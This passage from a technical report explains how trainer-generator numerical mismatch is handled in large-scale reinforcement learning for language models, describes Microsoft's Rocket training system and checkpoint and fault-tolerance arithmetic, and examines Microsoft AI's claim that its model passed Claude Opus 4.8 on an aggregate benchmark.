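where C is a fixed cap. If C is 2, a token with a ratio of 1.1 gets a weight of 1.1, and a token with a ratio of 1,000 gets a weight of 2 instead of swamping the rest of the batch. The cap introduces a small systematic error in exchange for much steadier updates. In the team's experiments, the method improved ordinary bf16 training and kept runs stable even when the generator used heavily quantised weights.

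Other developers discard suspicious data, as Microsoft AI did for MAI-Thinking-1 when a token's ratio exceeded 50. For V3.2, DeepSeek dropped whole rollouts based on the geometric mean of their token ratios. Taking the mean removes the effect of length, so in the example with a constant gap of 0.0005, the mean is 1.0005 whether the rollout has 100 tokens or 100,000.

These corrections work well when the mismatch is small. Jiang describes a run by the AI company Fireworks on the model GLM-5.2 in which clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with exactly matching probabilities clipped no tokens and stayed stable. Jiang also summarises a separate study, VeXact, in which ByteDance found that numerical mismatch alone could destabilise training and that correction methods were sensitive to their settings. The mismatch could also distort updates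 to the model's weights before a standard measure of the distance between the two sets of probabilities showed a problem.

### Using more precise numbers

A simpler approach is to reduce the rounding. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues that the mismatch is fundamentally a problem of precision and recommends replacing bf16 with FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 uses ten bits for a number's digits where bf16 uses seven, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers are eight times smaller. But FP16 has a much narrower range, so very small gradients can round down to zero and very large values can overflow, which is the main reason developers had moved to bf16. In the paper's experiments, switching to FP16 virtually eliminated the mismatch and made training faster and more stable.

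*Relax* (2026), which describes a reinforcement-learning system for models that handle several media, reports that switching from bf16 to FP16 reduced the average gap in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016 on a Qwen model with four billion parameters. This 7.7-fold reduction is close to the eightfold reduction that FP16's three extra bits of precision would predict. If the gaps were independent and normally distributed, the typical error in the ratio of a 20,000-token rollout would fall from a factor of about nine to about 1.3.

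The FP16 run also learned faster at first, reaching positive rewards after about 15 steps, while the bf16 run took 30. But the two runs finished with nearly the same reward, which counts against the view that the mismatch was holding the model back, at least for a small model and a fairly short run.

Higher precision helps only if both the trainer and the generator use it. *Defeating the trainer-generator* examines a setup in which the generator used bf16 and the trainer used a more accurate 32-bit format. The mismatch prevented the run from converging. Given this result, it was reasonable for Microsoft AI to use bf16 on both sides for MAI-Thinking-1, although FP16 on both sides would have left smaller numerical differences between them.

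### Replaying the expert choices

Better precision makes the trainer and generator less likely to choose different experts when two have nearly equal scores, but can't rule it out. Developers of mixture-of-experts models therefore often have the trainer reuse the generator's choices, as Microsoft AI did for MAI-Thinking-1. Wang (2026) divides this technique, called routing replay, into recording, replaying and training. The trainer still calculates how much weight to give each recorded expert, so the router can keep learning.

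With eight experts per token, 60 expert layers and two bytes per choice, the records for a 20,000-token rollout take up about 19 megabytes, which is manageable even for thousands of rollouts.

Replay handles the large jumps but leaves the ordinary rounding differences, so *Relax* treats replay and FP16 as complementary. Replay is also harder to justify as weight lag grows. After many updates, the current router might select other experts that are better suited, but the trainer still uses the old choices for that rollout.

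### Making the probabilities match exactly

Researchers can also remove the mismatch completely by making both programs round in the same places. Thinking Machines Lab set out the central requirement, batch invariance, in September 2025. The result for one piece of text must not depend on the size of the batch or on what else is in it. Batch-invariant code always divides a sum into the same blocks and adds them in the same order, even when another order would be faster.

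Two months later, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrated reinforcement learning with a generator and trainer that agreed to the last bit, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model earned less reward over 100 steps when the generator ran different code from the trainer. This was early evidence that exact agreement could improve learning, though from a very small model.

A model of that size fits on one GPU, but splitting a larger one across several raises a further problem. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) pointed out that same month that batch-invariant code is not enough when the generator and trainer split the model across different numbers of GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a sum, so a different split groups the additions differently. They solved this by fixing the whole order of additions in advance, like the bracket of a knockout tournament, and following it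 however many GPUs share the work. Jiang later applied the same idea to experts, combining their outputs in a fixed order regardless of which GPU holds which expert.

Zhang and colleagues at Google achieved exact agreement on 64 of Google's TPU chips with similar methods. They keep running totals in 32-bit precision and have every chip add the partial results in the same order. They also compare three calculations of the probabilities instead of two. The generator computes them once while producing the text and again from the finished text, and the trainer computes them a third time. If the first two differ, the fault is inside the generator. If only the third differs, the fault lies between the generator and the trainer. This narrows the search, since a disagreement in the final probability doesn't show which of thousands of operations caused it.

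For a while, the main objection to exact agreement was that it slowed training. The worst case was models with linear attention, a way of relating tokens to one another that takes less computation than standard attention. These models usually process long texts in chunks but generate text one token at a time, and the two procedures are mathematically identical but round differently. Jiang measured differences of up to 0.25 between individual outputs of a single layer. The TorchTitan team fixed this by making the trainer process text one token at a time too, which made training several times slower. Jiang's alternative keeps most of the work parallel, and more recent results on other kinds of model show an even smaller slowdown.

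| Software | Model | Reported cost of exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| TorchTitan and vLLM | models with linear attention | 2–3 times slower on maths, about 5 times slower on command-line tasks |
| IsoExec (August 2026) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25% more time per training step |
| vLLM (October 2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.7% lower generation throughput |
| vLLM (November 2026) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | rollout step within 10% of the fast version |

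The table measures the slowdowns in different ways. An 8.7% loss of throughput means generating the same text takes about 9.5% longer. With IsoExec, generation takes 31% longer, a larger increase than for the rest of the training step. The two projects used different models and hardware, so not all of the improvement between August and October came from better software.

The October result is still a considerable advance on the demonstration of a year earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, and Shen and colleagues report that vLLM and the trainer gave every sampled token the same log-probability, bit for bit, while running fast code. In November the project added Kimi K3.1 on the day it was released, and extended the method to AMD's chips. Aligning a new model used to take a lot of specialist work, but an AI agent can now do it by following the project's instructions.

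### REINFORCE Zero

The October work covered only synchronous training, where exact agreement makes every importance ratio equal to 1. Exact agreement was less obviously useful in asynchronous training, where weight lag makes the ratios differ from 1 anyway. Nvidia Research and the company Inferact tested it there with their method, REINFORCE Zero.

Its design is simple. The developers first align the generator's and trainer's code so that identical weights give identical probabilities. The trainer then uses the basic policy gradient and multiplies each token's contribution by its full importance ratio. It doesn't clip ratios or reject rollouts whose ratios look suspicious. Exact agreement also supplies the missing old probability, because π_old now equals μ_old. The ratio can therefore differ from 1 only because of weight lag.

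Shen and colleagues argue that this works because lag and numerical mismatch behave differently. Each update changes the weights slightly, so the probabilities drift smoothly from their recorded values, and the importance ratio can track the drift. Mismatch fluctuates, and it persisted in the experiments even when the trainer applied the ratio. A token's ratio might be high because the model has learned something or because the generator was processing a different number of rollouts, and only the first is a good reason to change the size of the update.

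The method trained stably for 20,000 updates. Its developers used lags of two and eight updates in mathematical reasoning and 64 in tasks where the model acts as an agent with tools. It completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training. The synchronous baseline also used aligned code, so this figure is the gain from asynchrony alone. The gain would be somewhat smaller compared with ordinary synchronous software, which isn't slowed by enforcing exact agreement.

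Twenty thousand updates is a long run. Microsoft AI said that MAI-Thinking-1's reinforcement learning lasted thousands of steps and collapsed several times. REINFORCE Zero's result suggests that some of the elaborate safeguards in methods of that kind may compensate for the effects of numerical errors without fixing the cause.

### Is exact agreement necessary?

Some researchers think that developers don't need to eliminate the mismatch if they correct for it properly. Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, says that eliminating it completely is impractical because doing so would slow generation too much. Ryabinin attributes the instability mainly to drift, a persistent bias between the two programs that builds up with every training step.

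The "add" and "multiply" options from the divisor problem show how such a bias can arise. Suppose both options now lead to the right answer, so both have an advantage of +0.5 over failed attempts elsewhere in the group. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.50, but the generator picks "add" 51% of the time. If the generator picked each option half the time, the pushes towards the two options would cancel out on average. Instead, the average push on the raw score of "add" is 0.5 × (0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5), or 0.005. As long as the generator keeps its bias, each step makes the model slightly more likely to add, though adding is no better than multiplying.

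Score centering adds a term to the update that cancels this drift. In Ryabinin's tests, on models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat methods that use the importance ratio when the generator was quantised, and its advantage grew with the mismatch. When rollouts were out of date, combining it with the importance ratio also worked better than using the ratio alone. Lambert lists two early uses in industry: the model Ripple-65B, and StableReinforce, a method in Thinking Machines Lab's training service, Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab popularised batch invariance but also offers this correction method, which suggests that it doesn't consider exact agreement the right solution for every customer.

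*Stable Asynchrony* supports the same view of weight lag. It finds that clipping and discarding data work at low lag, but that no existing version of either is robust at high lag, where a few rollouts with huge ratios can dominate an update. Its method, VCPO, controls the resulting noise and remained stable on maths and general reasoning at a lag of 128 updates, twice REINFORCE Zero's highest. This shows that a run can tolerate very old rollouts without REINFORCE Zero's recipe, but not that VCPO is the better method, because the tasks were different.

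Jiang's results also provide little evidence that exact agreement quickly produces a better model. Removing the mismatch brought no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Jiang values exact agreement partly because it makes failures easier to diagnose. If a run goes wrong after developers change the algorithm, the tasks and the software, they can at least rule out numerical mismatch as the cause.

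*vLLM V0 to V1* gives an example of why that helps. After its developers moved to a new version of the generator, training no longer matched their earlier results. They corrected how the generator reported probabilities, and the average importance ratio, the most obvious thing to check, settled extremely close to 1. But the training curves still differed, so the developers had to examine the default settings for caching and scheduling too. They recommend fixing the generator before adding corrections to the training objective. A correction might have hidden the faults without removing them.

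The argument that correcting the mismatch is more efficient than removing it has become weaker. In October 2026, a month after Ryabinin's paper appeared, vLLM reported exact agreement with an 8.7% loss of generation throughput. Quantisation is a stronger argument for correction, which is likely to remain useful there. A developer who runs the generator in 8 or 4 bits to save money deliberately creates a large mismatch, and can remove it only by giving up the saving or by making the trainer imitate the same rounding.

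For long runs at full precision, the evidence favours exact numerical agreement, mostly because of REINFORCE Zero's 20,000 updates and the Fireworks collapse. The experiments in which exact agreement made little difference were short, and a bias that accumulates with every step may not show up within 50 steps. But much of the evidence comes from people who build the alignment software, and the detailed comparisons are small compared with MAI Base 2. Ryabinin's largest model had about 1% as many parameters, and Jiang used eight GPUs.

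A developer planning a run of several months would probably still accept slower generation to reduce the risk of a collapse. If generation limits the speed of training and takes 9.5% longer, a 60-day run grows by less than six days. The team would lose more time than that if a single collapse forced it back to a checkpoint from a week earlier.

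## November 2026: what Microsoft has disclosed about Rocket, and how such systems work

Microsoft AI announced Rocket on X on 23 November 2026, more than five months after first naming the system in its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1. According to an article by the Indian news agency ANI, carried by Times of Oman the next day, Rocket can recover from hardware failures and adjust its computing resources during runs of weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, without restarting the whole process. Microsoft also said it had improved the system to keep the generator and trainer numerically consistent.

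Microsoft built Rocket because "small numerical mismatches and system inefficiencies compound" over such long runs. The mismatches damage what the model learns, and the inefficiencies waste time because thousands of GPUs may sit idle while a failed machine restarts or a slow rollout finishes. Nadella presented the work as a matter of cost. "Outcome per dollar is the frontier," he wrote, listing Rocket's long RL climbs alongside the efficient pre-training of MAI Base 2. ANI's article gives no figure for what Rocket saves and does not explain how Rocket detects a failure or moves work between machines. The methods other developers use are therefore the best guide to how it probably works.

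Any large system of this kind needs most of the announced features. PyTorch lists very similar requirements in a post about Miles, an open-source framework from the company RadixArk. The generator and trainer must stay synchronised, a mixture-of-experts model must choose matching experts in both, and long jobs need checkpoints and fault tolerance from the start. Miles uses SGLang as its generator, as Rocket did in June. Rocket's list of features therefore doesn't set it apart, though how well those features work on a model of nearly three trillion parameters might. ANI's article includes no measurements of that.

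Rocket is separate from Agent Lightning, a framework from Microsoft Research. *Agent Lightning* (Potts, 2026) presents version 1.0 as a lightweight framework of 3,500 lines that connects existing agents to reinforcement learning without rebuilding them. The framework trains an agent inside its real harness, the software that manages a model's tools and context. Microsoft AI built Rocket for a different purpose, to keep enormous training runs going.

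### Hardware failures and checkpoints

A large training run needs thousands of chips to work at the same time, so failures interrupt it often even when each chip is reliable. Meta published the best-known figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In 54 days of pre-training on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

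Fifty-four days is 1,296 hours, so the run stopped about once every 3.1 hours. The GPUs worked a combined 21.2 million hours in that time, or about 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption. A single GPU would need 5.8 years to work that long. For a cluster with the same failure rate,

hours between interruptions = 50,700 / number of GPUs

If each interruption stopped the whole run for 30 minutes, a cluster like Meta's would have about 233 interruptions in a 30-day month and lose 116 hours, which is 16% of the month and 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta kept Llama 3 in effective training for more than 90% of the time, so it must have lost less than 20 minutes per interruption on average.

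In a conventional restart, monitoring software detects that a machine has stopped responding. The control software then stops the job, replaces the machine with a spare, starts the programs again and reconnects them. Every GPU loads its share of the last checkpoint, and the trainer repeats the work it had done since that checkpoint.

Saving checkpoints more often means less work to repeat, but each save also takes time. If a save stops training for a time δ, the trainer saves once every T, and interruptions come every M on average, the fraction of time lost is roughly

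δ / T + T / (2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the time spent repeating lost work, because a failure erases half an interval's progress on average. The total is smallest when T = √(2δM), an approximation that the computer scientist John Young published in 1974.

For a model the size of MAI Base 2, δ can be large. A checkpoint that holds a 32-bit copy of every weight and one 32-bit running average for the optimiser is about 22 terabytes. Writing it to storage at 100 gigabytes per second takes nearly four minutes. With an interruption every 3.1 hours, the best interval between saves would be about 37 minutes, and saving and repeated work would together take 20% of the time. If each save stopped training for only five seconds, the best interval would be under six minutes, and saving and repeated work would take about 3% of the time.

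Microsoft's training software already avoids most of the pause. According to Microsoft AI, YOLO copies the data from the GPUs to the memory of their host machines during a training step. A background process then sends it to Azure storage while the GPUs continue training.

The pre-training of MAI-Base-1 is the best evidence of how well Microsoft handles failures. Microsoft AI reported a "goodput" of 90.0% on about 8,000 GPUs, meaning that 90% of the run's time went into useful training. The other 10% came to 51 hours, which implies the run took about 21 days. It was completely stopped for 14 of those hours and spent another 6.5 repeating work from before a failure. At Llama 3's failure rate, the run would have had about 82 interruptions, with an average stop of only about ten minutes. The actual number may have been quite different, since Microsoft used newer chips.

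The largest single loss, 18 hours, came from running below normal speed. Microsoft AI attributed this to checkpointing, network problems, memory pressure and changes in hardware health. A chip that slows down can waste nearly as much time as one that fails, because the GPUs have to combine their gradients before every update. If one works at 80% of normal speed, thousands of others wait for it. A system for runs of several months therefore has to detect slow machines as well as failed ones.

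### Recovering only the part that failed

In pre-training, every GPU works on the same update, so one failure usually stops them all. The generator and trainer in reinforcement learning are separate programs, so if a generating machine fails, the trainer can continue with rollouts from the others.

Microsoft AI says the largest reinforcement-learning job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,096 GPUs to generate rollouts and 768 to train. If interruptions were as frequent per GPU as in Llama 3's training, those 4,864 GPUs would have about 69 in a 30-day month, 58 affecting the generator and 11 the trainer. If each interruption stopped the whole system for 30 minutes, the job would lose about 35 hours, compared with less than six if only the trainer's failures stopped training.

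This is probably what Microsoft means by recovering without restarting the entire process, though it may use a different method. A system that isolates failures this way must first detect which part has failed, which is harder than in pre-training because a trainer waiting for rollouts can look much like one that has crashed. The system then restarts only that part, gives it the right weights and reconnects it to the parts that kept running.

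One failed generator GPU can still put many others out of action, because a model of this size doesn't fit on one chip. If each copy of the model occupies 64 GPUs, one failure stops all 64. That is only 1.6% of the 4,096 GPUs, but the copy may have been working on hundreds of rollouts. If the control software has saved their tokens elsewhere, another copy can continue them after processing the existing text, which is much quicker than generating it. A coding agent's rollout also depends on files and running programs, so the system must keep these on a separate machine, save them regularly, or rerun the agent's earlier commands.

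A trainer failure can leave the generator with newer weights than the trainer. Suppose the trainer saves a checkpoint at step 1,000, sends new weights to the generator at step 1,005 and fails at step 1,007. It restarts from step 1,000, but the generator still has the weights from step 1,005. The system can send the older weights to the generator and discard the rollouts made with the newer ones. It can also keep those rollouts and use their recorded probabilities to calculate the importance ratio, which works whether the rollouts came from an earlier or later version of the model, as long as that version is close to the current one.

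The checkpoint must also include more than the model and optimiser. In the June recipe, for instance, the trainer adjusts the upper clipping limit at every step, so a restart that reset the limit would change the training method mid-run. The checkpoint also needs to record which tasks the system has used and which rollouts are waiting in the queue.

Hardware recovery doesn't help if the model's weights are already damaged. Microsoft AI found with MAI-Thinking-1 that a checkpoint from before a collapse may already contain the damage. A run of several months therefore needs both fast recovery and numerical consistency. Numerical consistency can also help with recovery. If the generator and trainer should agree exactly when they use the same weights, any disagreement may point to a chip that is making errors without reporting them.

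### Slow rollouts

Most of the GPUs in MAI-Thinking-1's largest job generated text, so delays in generation waste a lot of GPU time. In a post about using its Dynamo software to reduce such bottlenecks, NVIDIA (2026) writes that inference (running a model to produce text) drives reinforcement learning.

At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 2,000 tokens takes 40 seconds, and one of 128,000 tokens, MAI-Thinking-1's final limit, takes 43 minutes. If the average rollout in a batch has 10,000 tokens, the longest has 128,000, and the generator doesn't replace rollouts as they finish, each place in the batch is in use for an average of 8% of the time. The waste would be somewhat smaller in practice, because a generator usually works faster on each remaining rollout as the batch empties.

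Asynchronous training avoids most of this waste, at the price of weight lag. But it doesn't solve the whole problem for a method like GRPO, because the trainer can't calculate a group's average score until every attempt has finished. If 1% of rollouts run to the maximum length, a group of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.99^128 ≈ 0.72

Nearly three quarters of the groups would then have to wait for a full-length rollout, while their finished rollouts became increasingly out of date. Microsoft AI's preliminary test of 16 attempts would have to wait for a full-length rollout in about 15% of cases. Other tasks can keep the GPUs busy in the meantime if enough of them are in progress.

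Developers can also start more rollouts than they need and cancel the slowest. This saves time but distorts the data, because the longest attempts tend to be on the hardest problems. Repeatedly discarding those attempts gives the model fewer chances to learn to solve hard problems, and may teach it to stop too early.

A better option for very long attempts is to pause them and continue later, possibly with newer weights. The system must then record which version of the model produced each token. If the weights have changed, the key-value cache, which is the model's memory of the earlier tokens, still comes from the old weights. The generator can keep this cache and accept a small inconsistency, or reprocess all the earlier text with the new weights.

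In June, Microsoft AI allowed long rollouts to finish unless they fell more than 40 training steps behind. If a step takes two minutes, a rollout has 80 minutes to finish, nearly twice what it would need to generate 128,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second. But an agent that runs a lot of software tests could use up the extra time. Microsoft says it wants Rocket to support more complex tasks, which will make this limit harder to meet.

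### Moving new weights to the generator

Each time the trainer sends out new weights, the whole model has to cross the network. At two bytes per parameter, MAI Base 2 takes up 5.6 terabytes. The transfer includes every expert, even though each token uses only a few, because the trainer may have changed any of them.

Assuming 64 GPUs per copy, as before, 4,096 GPUs would hold 64 copies of the model, which would receive a combined 358 terabytes at every update. Sending all this data through one typical fast network connection, at 50 gigabytes per second, would take two hours. Most of the rollouts started before the update would have finished by then.

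Splitting the transfer across many connections makes it manageable. Each of the 64 GPUs in a copy needs only its own part of the model, or about 88 gigabytes. If every GPU receives its part over its own connection, the copy can ideally load in less than two seconds. The copies can also pass data to one another, so the trainer doesn't have to send it 64 times. Real transfers take longer because the system also has to coordinate the machines and avoid congestion.

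The trainer and generator usually divide the model differently, so the software can't just copy one GPU's memory to another. It has to work out which parts of each matrix belong where, cut and combine them, and convert them if the generator uses a different number format. It then has to switch all the GPUs running a copy of the model to the new weights at the same moment, because a mix of old and new weights would be a model that the trainer had never produced.

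*RLAX* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning framework for Google's TPU chips. The framework uses parameter servers, machines that hold the current weights between the trainer and the generators. The trainer sends its weights there, and each generator collects them when it is ready. This lets the trainer and generators work at their own pace and makes it easier for a replacement machine to get the current model. But the servers need enough memory and network capacity for every transfer.

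The trainer can also reduce traffic by sending only the values that have changed. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If an update changes each weight by 0.000001, only about one in 120 rounded values changes, so the trainer would need to send about 23 billion values instead of 2.8 trillion. At six bytes for each value and its position, that comes to 0.14 terabytes, about a fortieth of the full model. The saving depends on the size of the updates, and a machine that misses an update needs the full weights again.

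For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI took five training steps between updates to the generator, which cut the number of weight transfers by four fifths. MAI Base 2 has nearly three times as many parameters, so each full transfer is nearly three times as large. Microsoft could have compensated by transferring weights faster, or by sending them less often and accepting more lag. ANI's article doesn't say which Microsoft chose.

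### Adding and removing machines

The best division of GPUs between generator and trainer changes as a model learns. In the June recipe, Microsoft AI raised the rollout length limit from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Longer rollouts need more memory for their caches, so each generator can handle fewer at a time. A division that works well early in training may therefore leave the trainer short of data later.

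The filter on tasks has a similar effect. If half of the completed groups have a useful success rate, the generator has to produce two rollouts for every one the trainer uses. If the share falls to a quarter because the model has mastered many of its tasks, the generator has to produce four. To keep the trainer working at the same speed, the run then needs either twice the generating capacity or harder tasks.

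Adding a generator is fairly simple. The new machines load the current weights, pass a few tests and start accepting tasks. To remove one, the system stops sending it tasks and either lets it finish its rollouts or moves them elsewhere. Neither change needs to interrupt the trainer.

Changing the size of the trainer is harder, because its GPUs share one set of weights and optimiser data. The system has to pause at the end of a step, redistribute the weights and optimiser data, and reconnect the GPUs. It should also keep the total batch the same so that the change doesn't affect learning. With 12,000 rollouts per step, each of 768 GPUs handles 15.6 on average. If the trainer loses 64 GPUs, the remaining 704 handle about 17 each, and each step takes roughly 9% longer.

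Even with the same batch, the new division can change the rounding, which could undo the numerical agreement Microsoft wants. If Rocket can resize the trainer and keep its results exactly consistent, it must add numbers in a fixed order, as some of the exact-agreement systems do. The problem is much smaller if Rocket resizes only the generator's pool of copies.

Developers may also need to give machines back. *RLAX* reports that its framework can give up its chips at any time, so that more important jobs, such as serving a model to users, can reclaim them immediately. Microsoft runs Copilot and rents computing power to OpenAI and many others, so it could use this to train on spare GPUs when demand is low and return them when demand rises. However, Microsoft hasn't said whether Rocket works this way, and "adjust computing resources" could mean something more modest, such as replacing failed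 machines.

### Beam and Forge V2.0

Other developers also run reinforcement learning at this scale. Lambert writes that big runs now use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks, with tasks in about a million environments. The clearest example is the developer Reflection's four-week run for Beam, which used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to produce over 100 million rollouts.

By those figures, the run used about 7.1 million GPU-hours, or at most 4.2 GPU-minutes per rollout, including training. The system completed an average of more than 40 rollouts per second for four weeks. At Llama 3's failure rate, it would have had about 139 interruptions. If each had stopped everything for 30 minutes, the run would have lost nearly three days, so fast recovery would matter a lot even in a run much shorter than those Microsoft has in mind.

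Forge V2.0, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, trains a model closer in size to Rocket's. *Forge V2.0* (2026), published on 4 December, describes reinforcement learning with three trillion parameters on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. MiniMax used the system to train M4, which it reports has 2.74 trillion parameters in total and 66 billion active (MiniMax, 2026). M4 therefore needs almost as much memory for its weights as MAI Base 2, but about 18% less arithmetic per token.

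MiniMax developed Forge in two stages. The first version showed that Forge could train many kinds of agent from start to finish, including "white-box" agents, whose internal workings the developer can inspect, and "black-box" agents, which the training system can only observe from outside. The second version focused mainly on scale, and MiniMax says it improved stability, throughput and flexibility. Microsoft has much the same aims, though MiniMax puts more emphasis on agents.

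Forge V2.0 also supports a context of one million tokens, nearly eight times the longest rollout for MAI-Thinking-1. Generating that much text in one rollout at 50 tokens per second would take 5.6 hours. Ten thousand chips with Llama 3's failure rate would have an interruption about every 5.1 hours, so a system that lost all its unfinished rollouts at every failure would have about a one-in-three chance of completing such a rollout on the first try. In practice, much of a long context is likely to be documents and tool output, which the model processes quickly, but isolating failures still becomes more important as tasks get longer.

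The figures below compare the runs. The last column applies Llama 3's failure rate to each run and is not a measurement by any of the developers.

| Reinforcement learning for | Chips | Other details of scale | Estimated time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1, largest job | 4,864 | rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens | 10 hours |
| MAI Base 2, with Rocket | "thousands" | system supports runs of weeks or months | 17 hours with 3,000 chips, 5 with 10,000 |
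| Beam | about 10,500 | four weeks, over 100 million rollouts | 5 hours |
| MiniMax M4, with Forge V2.0 | cluster of 10,000 | context of one million tokens | 5 hours |

Beam and M4 make Microsoft's claim more plausible but less distinctive, because they show that other developers can run reinforcement learning at a similar scale. Reflection and MiniMax have finished and released their models, while Microsoft announced Rocket with its run still in progress. Rocket may be better at very long runs, but a comparison would need figures for how much useful training each system gets from its chips.

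The similarities between Rocket, Forge and the system behind Beam come from the size of the models and the problems that all large clusters share. They do not show that Rocket has the same design as either of the others, and Microsoft did not compare them in the announcement that ANI reported.

### What Microsoft has left out

The most important missing figure is the amount of computation. "Thousands of GPUs" for "weeks or months" covers a wide range. Microsoft pre-trained MAI Base 2 for 38 days in August and September, so reinforcement learning on the finished base model could have run for at most about eleven weeks before the company announced Rocket. Three weeks on 3,000 GPUs would be 1.5 million GPU-hours, about a tenth of the roughly 14.6 million used for pre-training. Eleven weeks on 9,000 GPUs would be 16.6 million, slightly more than pre-training used.

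Microsoft said that Rocket can support training for months, but these dates mean that the run on MAI Base 2 had lasted less than three months. ANI's article doesn't give the run's length, the number of failures, or the share of time spent on useful training. The 90% goodput for MAI-Base-1 is encouraging, but it comes from a pre-training run of about three weeks with a different kind of workload.

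The article also gives no details of the reinforcement-learning method for MAI Base 2. Microsoft may still use the GRPO objective, graders and task filters from June, since it intended its "hill-climbing machine" for later models. It may equally have changed them to suit a larger model that can also process images. The mix of tasks is just as important, because a run of mostly maths problems strains the system much less than one with long software tasks.

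Microsoft hasn't said whether the generator's and trainer's numerical results now match exactly or only differ less than before. Publishing one number, such as the average difference in log-probability between the two at identical weights, would settle this. Readers could also use it to judge how much Rocket has improved since the version that trained MAI-Thinking-1, whose runs sometimes collapsed.

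The announcement, as ANI reported it, included neither Rocket's code nor any ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to measure its effect. Microsoft AI credits Rocket with helping its models improve on reasoning tests, including the one on which it claims to have passed Claude Opus 4.8. Rocket surely contributed, since the model could not have completed a long training run without such a system. But MAI Base 2 was also a much stronger starting point than MAI-Base-1, and the tasks and training method may have improved too. Microsoft could separate these effects by training the same base model on the same tasks with the old and new versions of Rocket, then publishing both sets of scores.

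## The claim to have passed Claude Opus 4.8, and what has been tested

Microsoft AI tracks its models' progress with an aggregate reasoning benchmark, which combines several public and private tests into one score. According to the ANI article in Times of Oman, the division said its model had recently surpassed Claude Opus 4.8 on this benchmark and was on track to overtake OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "in the coming weeks". The article names none of the tests and gives no scores, so the size of the claimed lead over Opus 4.8 is unclear. The forecast was still unresolved on 5 December, twelve days after the announcement.

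In June, Microsoft AI named its tests and published scores for MAI-Thinking-1 and its rivals, so readers could judge how close the models were. Readers can't judge the gap from the claim to have passed Claude Opus 4.8, because it was made without scores and on an unnamed mixture of tests.

### Where the two rivals stood in November

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, so the model was almost six months old when Microsoft claimed to have passed it. By June, Anthropic was already using it as a fallback for a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards could send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

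Opus 4.8 may also not have been far ahead of Opus 4.6, though this rests on one user's impression. In craigmart's forum thread *Claude Opus 4.8*, the user wrote that the claimed gains for versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were each fairly modest, and that the differences were hard to notice in use.

GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly newer. The newsletter issue *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* reported around early July that OpenAI had begun a limited release.

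Anthropic and OpenAI had both released better models by November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Blake, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, combines nine tests into one index score. When it introduced the current version of the index in late October, Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best model from any other company, with 50. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

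Passing Opus 4.8 would therefore put Microsoft roughly six months behind Anthropic in reasoning. The gap is probably wider, because this estimate compares a public release date with the date of a checkpoint from an unfinished run. Anthropic would have had its own checkpoints at that level before May.

### How weights can decide the winner

An aggregate score is usually a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

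Each s is the score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The weights add up to 1. Someone has to choose them, and the choice can change which model comes first. Suppose two models take three tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Plain average | Average if test 1 counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Model B | 80 | 75 | 68 | 74.3 | 75.75 |

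Model B leads by a point if all three tests count equally. If test 1 counts for half and the others for a quarter each, model A leads by 1.75 points. Model A takes the lead when test 1's weight reaches about 39%, if the other two share the rest equally. Model A also wins if the developer counts the tests each model wins, since it scores higher on two of the three.

No way of weighting the tests is neutral. Even equal weights give maths twice the influence of science if the developer includes two maths tests and one science test.

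Artificial Analysis publishes the weight it gives each test, which ranges from 5% to 15%, but small differences in its ranking still depend on those weights. A lead of just under seven points on a single test weighted at 15% adds one point to a model's overall lead, and one point was the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in October.

Tests that have become too easy can shrink the gap between models without changing their order. If both models in the example also scored 97 on a fourth test, and all four counted equally, model B's lead would fall from 1 point to 0.75. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September because leading models scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench as legacy tests. Microsoft AI reported MAI-Thinking-1's results on all three in June.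 If Microsoft AI's aggregate still relies on public tests like these, its private tests probably determine which model leads in most close comparisons.

### Private tests

Private tests keep the answers out of training data, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or withheld answers, partly to stop developers from gaming the results.

But Artificial Analysis doesn't train the models it ranks. Microsoft AI chose both the training tasks and the aggregate, so the same people's idea of a good problem may have shaped both. If so, Microsoft's model practised on problems much like those in the private tests, while Opus 4.8 did not. This can happen even if no test question enters the training data.

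A team can also fit its model to a private test without training on it. Suppose it tries fifty changes to its data or settings and keeps the ones that raise the aggregate score. Some of those changes improve reasoning in general, but others just happen to help with these particular questions. The usual safeguard is a second set of questions that the team doesn't look at until it has made its choices. Microsoft may have such a set, and a score on it would be much stronger evidence than the score that guided development.

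### Effort and test software

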